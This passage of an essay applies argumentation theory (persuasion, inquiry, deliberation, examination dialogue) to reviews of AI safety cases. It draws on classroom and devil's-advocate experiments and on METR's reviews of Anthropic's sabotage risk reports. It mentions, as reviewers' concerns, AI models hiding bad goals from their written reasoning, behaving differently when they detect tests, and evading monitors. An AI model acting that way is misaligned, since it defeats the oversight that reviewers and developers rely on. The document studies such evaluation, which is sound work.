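| Alone | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The consensus group wrote significantly better arguments than the persuasion group, with a moderate effect size (*r* = .30). It also scored higher on facts, but not significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the goal affects how people argue than that it affects how much they learn.

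In their final plans, 22 of the 34 pupils in the consensus group recognised limitations in their own proposals, compared with 12 of the 31 in the persuasion group. A developer who writes a safety case also needs to be willing to recognise its limitations. The persuasion group averaged 4.45 bare assertions and denials per dialogue, such as "I'm right and that's all", compared with 2.11 in the consensus group.

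Garcia-Milà, Gilabert and colleagues (2013) reported in *The effect of argumentative task goal on the quality of argumentative discourse* that a consensus group did better on five of six argument structures containing rebuttals. Their groups numbered 31 and 34, so the pupils were probably the same, and the paper should not count as an independent replication.

Studies of adults have found similar effects. Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015), in *Arguing to Agree*, found that people who argued about capital punishment with the goal of reaching consensus later wrote essays with less my-side bias, the tendency to ignore opposing views. Villarroel Caceres, Garcia-Mila and Felton (2018), in *Argumentative discourse goals and their impact*, found that the consensus group improved more overall, but confirmation bias fell after dialogue in both groups, so some of the benefit may come simply from talking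 to someone who disagrees.

### When persuasion did better

Shi (2024) obtained a different result in *The effects of discourse goals on written arguments in elementary school students*, a study of 267 fourth-graders, aged about ten, at a school in eastern China. Three classes argued to persuade, two argued to reach agreement and three had ordinary lessons. The pupils passed a sheet of paper back and forth to discuss four topics, including whether a town should build a timber mill, and then wrote essays.

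Pupils assigned to persuade and pupils assigned to deliberate mentioned opposing arguments about equally often, but on the last two topics the persuasion group was more likely to answer them rather than just list them. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the persuasion group's refutations attacked the opposing argument directly, compared with 20 to 25 per cent of the deliberation group's. The persuasion group also used more evidence.

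Shi suggests that young children may benefit more from persuasion because they already know how to do it. She notes that earlier research on adults had favoured consensus. In a 2016 experiment she describes, trainee teachers saw graphs that supported or contradicted their opinions, and those seeking consensus were more likely to interpret the contradictory graphs correctly. The Chinese result comes from comparing three classes with two, so one unusual class could have had a large influence. *Persuasion versus deliberation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for persuasion in the dialogues of 168 pupils. Shi's two dialogue groups also totalled 168, so these are probably the same children.

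Age cannot explain all the contrary evidence. Felton and Crowell cite a 2010 study by Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz in which undergraduates with a persuasion goal were more competitive but also did more critical reasoning. They also cite Thiebach, Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2016), who found that people looking for similarities between their views could accept ideas without examining them. A safety reviewer who has to reach agreement by Friday could easily do the same.

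The studies also measured different skills. The Spanish researchers gave credit for admitting the limits of one's own plan, while Shi measured how well pupils dealt with objections. Skill at refuting objections helps a safety review when the objection is mistaken, but makes an accident more likely when it is correct. The essay questions in both studies had no known right answer, so the scores cannot show which goal leads people to the truth.

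*Dialogue vs. Debate* (Wald, Apalkova and colleagues, 2021) reports that people told to understand each other's opinions shared more information, and so made better decisions, than people told to convince each other. This is the nearest of these experiments to a test of inquiry, although understanding an opinion is not the same as testing whether it is true. The study appeared as a conference poster, so one should not rely on it heavily.

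### Assigned and sincere dissent

An organisation could order someone to disagree instead of asking two parties to co-operate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments on devil's advocates. In the first, groups of four sat at computers and discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each participant saw messages that the experimenters had written in advance. In some groups, one supposed member sincerely favoured a much larger award. In others, that member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

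Participants who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original position. The devil's advocate exercise is meant to make people question their position, but it seems to have made these participants more sure of theirs.

In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to hold the opposite view and one known to believe what she was saying. The arguments were again identical. Participants then proposed more and better solutions to a management problem after hearing the sincere dissenter than after any of the devil's advocates. Even the devil's advocate who believed her own argument was less effective than the sincere dissenter, because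 people knew she had been asked to make it.

The experimenters wrote the dissenter's arguments, so they could measure only how the listeners thought. The experiments therefore do not show that a reviewer assigned to oppose a case reasons worse than one who really disagrees. The more direct implication for safety review is that a design team may dismiss a colleague's objection if it knows that she had to find one. This is less of a risk for a regulator who can refuse a licence, because the operator must answer her whether or not it thinks she is sincere.

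*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, examining what information they looked for as well as what they thought. Some groups agreed at the start and others were split, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from favouring information that supported their preferred option. A company choosing between two equally competent internal reviewers might therefore pick the one who already doubts the design.

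### What nobody has tested on safety reviewers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving challengers the explicit goal of finding flaws, to counter developers' bias. This is sensible, but no published experiment appears to have given safety case reviewers different goals and compared what they found. The usability trial by Yuan, Kelly and Xu included no such comparison, and Kirchev and colleagues used their program to run conversations they had written themselves.

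Research on practitioners describes what reviewers do, but doesn't compare reviewers given different instructions. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), five of 19 participants said they checked whether the premises supported the conclusion at each step of the argument. Others used checklists based on international standards or their own organisation's experience. Reviewers with such habits might be less affected by an instruction to "inquire" or "persuade" than schoolchildren were.

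Four differences limit how far the experiments apply to expert review:

- **Stakes.** The students lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas an operator may lose a licence or a contract.
- **Information.** Shi gave every pupil the same list of evidence, and the Spanish pupils shared their background texts. In safety review, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out, most reviewers know much less about the system than its developers do. The classroom experiments therefore cannot show whether a persuasion goal makes people hide things.
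- **Writing.** Several of the experiments used written messages, so writing itself is no great obstacle. But their participants could reply to each point, and some reviewers cannot. The team behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gave only a first response to a published case. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected it quickly because of problems they found early, and asked for missing information before spending more time on it.
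- **Expertise.** Law students know how to argue, but they were not judging a technical system in which a mistake has a definite answer.

The first two differences make it risky to expect the benefits of a consensus goal in a formal review. The results apply better to colleagues reviewing an early draft, who have less at stake and can talk to each other.

### An experiment that would test it

In a proposed experiment, researchers would recruit qualified assessors and randomly give each of them one of three goals: to accept the safety case only if the proponent persuades them, to find out with the proponent whether the system is safe, or to agree with the proponent on what to do with the system. Each assessor would review two cases of similar length in random order, one sound and one with twelve planted faults. Six faults would be in the arguments and evidence, and six would be hazards left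 out of the hazard list. The sound case is necessary because, without it, an assessor who objected to everything would appear to be an excellent reviewer.

At first, a researcher would play the proponent and answer questions from a prepared file, so that every assessor could get the same information by asking for it. The main measures would be the number of planted faults each assessor found, the number of false alarms and whether the final verdict was right. Assessors with the persuasion goal might find more faults in the written argument, and those with the inquiry goal might find more missing hazards, so the two kinds of fault need to be counted separately.

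Assessors would also raise unplanned objections, and independent judges who did not know the assigned goals would have to rate them. The judges may disagree, so the experiment would need to check how far they agreed, as *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) does for manual reviewers of 171 AI-generated defeaters from two industrial cases.

The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose the number of faults found has a standard deviation of 2.5, and a difference of 1.5 faults between two goals is worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

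*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.5 / 1.5)² ≈ 44 assessors.

Correcting for three comparisons between goals raises the required sample to about 59 assessors per group, or 177 in all. That many qualified assessors would be hard to find, so researchers might try the materials on engineering graduates first.

To study sincere dissent, researchers could show each assessor a one-page summary of the case and ask for a private opinion before assigning a goal. They could then compare assessors in the persuasion group who already doubted the case with those who had thought it safe. This comparison would be weaker than the main one, because the doubters might be better engineers.

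A second stage would use real proponents, each with a private file of ten unfavourable test records. Half the proponents, chosen at random, would earn a bonus if the assessor accepted the case. The researchers would count how many records each proponent disclosed without being asked and how many claims each withdrew or revised. If the inquiry goal increased disclosure only among proponents without a bonus, regulators would have good reason to rely on a legal duty to disclose instead of an appeal for co-operation.

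## Deciding which type a real review belongs to

Researchers running that experiment would tell each assessor which goal to pursue. Real reviewers seldom get such clear instructions, and a document labelled "independent review" may record an argument, an investigation or advice on a decision. Readers need to know which it is before they can judge how well the reviewer did it.

### Five questions

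The following test is inferred from the features that define the types of dialogue and from later work on burdens of proof and the power to decide.

| Question | Persuasion | Inquiry | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the review? | Someone made a claim that someone else doubts or denies | People need to know whether a claim is true | Someone has to choose what to do |
| What result ends it? | The doubter accepts the claim, or the proponent withdraws it | Proof, disproof, or a finding that the evidence can do neither | A chosen course of action |
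| Who may decide? | The doubter decides whether to accept the claim | Nobody decides by authority, since the evidence has to meet the agreed standard | The people who can carry out the choice |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The proponent | Everyone shares the work of proving or disproving the claim | Nobody at the start, but anyone who recommends an option has to justify it |
| What must each side disclose? | Only what its own argument needs, unless a rule requires more | Everything relevant | Relevant facts and its own preferences |

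The first question is usually the least useful, because almost every review begins when someone submits a document. The second and third are more useful, because a review is probably not a deliberation if it can end without anyone choosing an action, or if nobody in it has the power to act.

The answers may also point to different types. Walton reproduces a consultation from the haemophilia research in which a doctor urges a patient to be treated for hepatitis. The patient says that he feels well and has always avoided medicine. The doctor answers that the virus can cause no symptoms for thirty years, puts the chance of success at 80 per cent and promises that they can stop if the side effects are too bad. The patient agrees. The doctor had a position to defend from early on, which suggests persuasion, but the researchers classed the exchange as deliberation. The answers to the second and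 third questions support that classification. The consultation was about whether to start treatment, the patient could refuse, and convincing him that the drug works would not have settled whether to take it.

### A colleague, an assessor and a regulator

Suppose an engineer asks a colleague to read her draft safety case for an insulin pump so that she can find mistakes while they are easy to correct. Both of them are looking for faults, and the review ends when she has dealt with what they found. The colleague can normally see any file he asks for, but he has no power to approve the pump. This review is close to inquiry. It becomes persuasion if the engineer starts defending the draft, or if her manager won't let the project continue until the colleague signs a form.

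An independent assessor usually arrives later, when the company has already concluded that the pump is safe. She reports whether the case supports that claim. The company has the burden of proof, and her contract determines what it must show her. Her review is therefore mainly persuasion, even if she is friendly and has no opinion of the pump beforehand. The board then considers her report when it deliberates. Buhl and colleagues allow the reviewer in such a process to be inside or outside the company, so independence alone does not determine which type a review is.

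Most of the answers for a regulator's review are in the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors. The operator owns the case and so bears the burden of proof, and the inspectors judge its argument and evidence as a party to a persuasion dialogue would. But ONR's ten-yearly reviews end with both its view of the operator's argument and its regulatory intentions, which are a decision about what to do, as in deliberation.

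Deciding whether to let a plant start operating divides in the same way. The operator tries to persuade the inspectors that the plant is safe enough, and officials then decide whether to permit operation and on what conditions. Calling the whole process "persuasion" would hide the second step, in which the officials must give their own reasons.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. They concluded that the models then in use posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the report.

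METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether the evidence and reasoning supported the report's conclusion. For each main claim, METR judged separately whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous and whether METR agreed. Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the passages the company planned to remove from the public version.

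METR saw the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, asked for more detail in five areas and interviewed an employee.

It accepted the overall conclusion and all nine of the report's claims about particular routes to sabotage. It disputed parts of the reasoning, and its final version listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, none of which it thought serious enough to overturn the conclusion. The significant issues were that:

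- a model might hide bad goals without ever putting them into words in its written reasoning;
- a model might recognise tests, and behave differently in them, without visibly reasoning about it; and
- the report did not explain how Anthropic had judged the complexity of the actions needed for some kinds of sabotage.

METR recommended, among other things, that Anthropic document incidents more thoroughly and test its monitoring on models with known faults.

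Most of the five answers point to persuasion. Anthropic had a conclusion to defend, and METR decided only whether to accept it. METR had no power to withdraw the models, so it was not deliberating over their deployment. No dispute had prompted the review, but METR's role as reviewer was to question Anthropic's conclusion.

Disclosure is the exception, because that part of the exchange was much more like an inquiry. Anthropic's first answers to the checklist indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A persuader who only wanted to win would have had no reason to look so hard.

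Anthropic had the global burden of proof throughout. When METR asked how Anthropic knew its monitors were accurate, Anthropic also took on what Walton calls a tactical burden. A party judges for itself whether it has this burden by asking whether it is likely to lose if it offers no more evidence.

A later review shows why it helps to distinguish persuasion from inquiry. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of another Anthropic report, from February 2026, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the argument inadequate. It thought that a staff survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. It recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers. Yet METR agreed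 that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

So although METR believed the report's conclusion, Anthropic had not rationally persuaded METR of it, in Walton's sense. The report did not establish that conclusion, but an inquiry into it could also use METR's evidence. Readers who consider only whether METR agreed will miss the report's failure, and they may think the model was dangerous if they consider only whether the report was adequate.

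The newest outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covers the same section of a later report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could request an external review of that report, but had not done so when the blogger thezvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review was part of its wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

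This divided verdict is still mainly persuasion, but its second half bears more on a decision. An early warning is useful only if somebody responds to it, so people at Anthropic who disagree with METR about the threshold may also disagree about what to do next. METR can tell them they may have missed a warning, but its review does not give it the power to choose their response.

The terms of disclosure have changed too. In 2025, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving access like an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede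 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six researchers have company computers and office space. Staff may talk to them as colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model design. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that conducts narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's approval before publishing.

Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators, which is an aim suited to inquiry. But sharing more information does not by itself give the reviewer any of the burden of proof or any part in the decision, so METR could work in Anthropic's offices and still be the party that Anthropic has to persuade.

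### Safety cases before a training run at OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses safety documents at an earlier point. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to deployment.

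The document is prompted by the need to decide whether to continue the run, so it belongs to a deliberation, although the people deciding must first settle whether the safeguards work. The guidelines also suggest tracking whether models detect that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block progress. Such a threshold resembles the essential criteria in Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton's model of deliberation, because a product's usefulness cannot make up for failing it.

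OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the review requirement beyond training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

If METR finds an argument inadequate, Anthropic can revise the report while people go on using the model, but OpenAI's training run should not continue if its reviewers find the documentation inadequate. OpenAI's reviewers therefore have to set a standard of proof, even though OpenAI admits that nobody can yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Without a standard, they could easily let training continue just because the documentation is the best OpenAI can produce.

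Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of verifying and auditing such claims. Companies do not normally make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might undermine human control. If a company states no definite claim, the fourth question has no answer, because there is nothing for anyone to prove. The reviewers would then be seeking information, or looking for a claim worth testing. METR's reviews suggest that the problem is less general, since Anthropic's conclusions were definite enough to dispute. But Cotra's point about measurement still applies, and is a reason to let reviewers answer that the evidence cannot settle the matter.

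### Testing answers for consistency

METR's checklist belongs to a different tradition of questioning, one that goes back to Socrates. Blair (1997), in *The Limits of the Dialogue Model of Argument*, describes exchanges in which one party asks yes-or-no questions and tries to lead the other into contradicting an earlier statement. His scheme works as follows, with an invented developer supplying the answers:

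1. *p*: Reading the model's reasoning reveals every attempt at sabotage.
2. *r*: Training has penalised some of that reasoning.
3. *r* → *s*: If so, the model leaves some of its thoughts out.
4. *t*: Some attempts at sabotage would show only in the thoughts it leaves out.
5. (*t* ∧ *s*) → ¬*p*: If both *t* and *s* are true, reading the reasoning does not reveal every attempt.

The second and third answers imply *s*. Together with the fourth and fifth, *s* implies ¬*p*, which contradicts the first. The developer has to withdraw an answer, but the contradiction does not show which one is false. Perhaps the training had no such effect, in which case the developer should withdraw the third.

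Some theorists treat this kind of questioning as a separate type, called examination dialogue. In a 2005 paper, Paul Dunne, Sylvie Doutre and Trevor Bench-Capon described a questioner who draws out a respondent's position, either to learn how well the respondent understands a topic or to expose an inconsistency. In 2006, Walton put more emphasis on finding out what a witness or an expert knows, with critical questioning as a way to test it. Catching the developer in a contradiction can be a success in itself on the 2005 account, whereas on Walton's the questioner would also want to know what the training actually did.

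METR's procedure fits Walton's account better. METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm each assumption and requested a short explanation. To check for misrepresentation, it then got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview only one and noticed no substantial inconsistency. Asking about the training pressure again was more useful, because Anthropic then corrected its own answer.

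Much of what many reviewers do may be better described as examination than as persuasion. A regulator's inspector may spend weeks checking the maintenance schedule against the staff rota and the drawings against the plant. Persuasion is a poor description of that work, because she can do it without holding any view about safety or trying to change anyone's mind.

But examination describes only part of a safety review. A developer's answers can be consistent because they all rest on the same mistaken measurement, and an operator can give contradictory answers about a valve in a safe plant, so someone still has to decide whether the evidence supports the safety claim. It makes more sense to treat examination as a dialogue that reviewers can embed in persuasion or inquiry.

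### Whether a safety case is part of a dialogue

Blair mainly questions whether dialogue is a good model for long arguments at all. He ranks exchanges by how much argument a speaker may put into one turn. Yes-or-no answers rank lowest. Further up, a speaker may give a single argument, then support its premises, then support that support. At the top, a speaker presents a whole case in one turn, including replies to objections and refutations of alternatives.

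Exchanges near the bottom are like duets, in which each party has to respond to what the other has just said, but a whole case is a solo. Its author can choose which objections to answer, and does not know exactly who will read it or what they already accept. Blair argues that rules for duets may therefore not apply to solos. For example, one rule of critical discussion forbids presenting a premise as an agreed starting point when it is not, but an author with a large and varied audience often cannot tell what its members have agreed to.

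A safety case is a solo argument that may run to hundreds of pages, and its readers may include the operator's maintenance staff, a regulator and people who live near the plant. The engineers might find it obvious that a set of tests represents real use, while everyone else doubts it. Walton's third condition for rational persuasion, that the other party accepts the premises, is hard to apply until we know whose acceptance counts.

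The objection is much weaker against the review that follows. Between 20 August and 26 October 2025, METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts, questions and answers, and both revised their writing. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues and the final one listed 12, some of them new. This was a dialogue, although a slow one with very long turns. The checklist went further by breaking the case into short questions that Anthropic could not answer with a general defence of its report.

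Blair would probably accept this distinction, since he agrees that every argument involves at least two sides, even when only one is present. But his objection limits what a reviewer can do if she has only the finished document and cannot reach its author. She can point out that a premise needs support, but she cannot treat the author's silence as a refusal to answer, because she has not asked him anything.

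### One model or several

A different objection is that the typology has too many types. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed the theory of argument called pragma-dialectics, use critical discussion as an ideal model for analysing argumentative discourse in general. On this view, a licensing hearing and a review between colleagues would be the same type of dialogue, in which one party defends a standpoint and another tests it, even though their institutional settings and procedures differ.

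Blair (2006), in *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, tests this view on what he calls an epistemic investigation, an attempt to find out how well justified a proposition is. He avoids the word "inquiry" because Walton uses it for something stricter that aims at proof. Blair's investigators gather arguments for and against each hypothesis, look for weaknesses in those arguments, revise the arguments and hypotheses, and then judge which hypothesis has the best support. They can repeat the earlier steps as often as their resources allow.

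This appears not to be a critical discussion, because nobody needs to have an opinion at the start and every investigator has to look for arguments on both sides. Blair rejects the idea that an undecided person is arguing with herself, because someone who cannot choose between two answers has not committed herself to either. The same applies to an assessor who starts reading a safety case with no idea whether the plant is safe.

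Yet he finds that one can analyse each part of an investigation as a critical discussion, by treating a hypothesis as a standpoint and the arguments against it as an opponent's. He resolves this by distinguishing a special model, which describes people resolving a disagreement under the rules of pragma-dialectics, from a general model, which describes any exchange of arguments for and against something, whatever the participants' aims. Only the general model has the wide scope that its supporters claim.

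This seems right for safety reviews, and it explains why persuasion and inquiry permit almost the same moves. A supporter of the single model could also split METR's review of May 2026 into separate discussions of two standpoints, "the risk is low" and "this report shows that the risk is low". But the single model helps less with what happens outside the exchange of arguments. It allows parties to choose a favourable angle and present their case to best effect within the rules. Blair sees no place for this in an investigation, where nobody is trying to win. If Anthropic and METR were investigating together, Anthropic would have been as responsible as METR for catching the miscounted survey response.

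Blair lets an argument in an investigation stand until someone gives a reason to doubt it, because a demand to support every premise would never end. Applied alone to a safety case, that rule would favour the operator, who may be the only person with enough information to find the weak premise. Blair partly addresses this problem. Once there are plausible arguments on both sides, neither stands by default, so a reviewer needs only one decent argument that the system is unsafe to put the operator's case in question. It would be safer still to keep presuming that the system is unsafe, and to use Blair's rule only for the smaller premises.

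### When the parties want different things

Each of Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types has a shared goal, but the parties to a safety case review may not share one. An operator may want a licence as soon as possible, while the regulator wants to know whether the cooling system works. If each pursues its own goal throughout a year-long review, there may be no answer to which type of dialogue they are having.

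This problem arises when the parties disagree about what would finish the review, what each must disclose or who will then decide. Written terms can settle these points even if neither side changes its motives. Different private goals alone don't cause the problem. The doctor wanted the patient treated and the patient wanted to avoid medicine, but both took part in choosing what to do.

The best defence of the typology against all these objections is that it supplies standards for judging a review, as Walton's term "normative models" implies. In its 2025 review, for example, METR could not directly verify some of the figures that Anthropic gave it for the computing power behind its models. A full inquiry would have needed an independent check of those figures. Identifying that gap is more useful than debating whether the exchange counts as an inquiry, because it tells readers to rely less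 on any conclusion that depends on the figures.

This defence could make the typology impossible to criticise, because its defenders can always blame the review when the two don't match. Anyone applying a standard to a review therefore has to explain why it suits that review's purpose. It would be unreasonable to fault an engineer's first reading of a colleague's draft for failing to prove anything, or METR for failing to decide whether Anthropic should withdraw a model. But if a company cites an outside review to justify releasing a system, it is fair to ask whether the reviewer examined that release, including its safeguards and users, or only found that an earlier report was mostly well argued.
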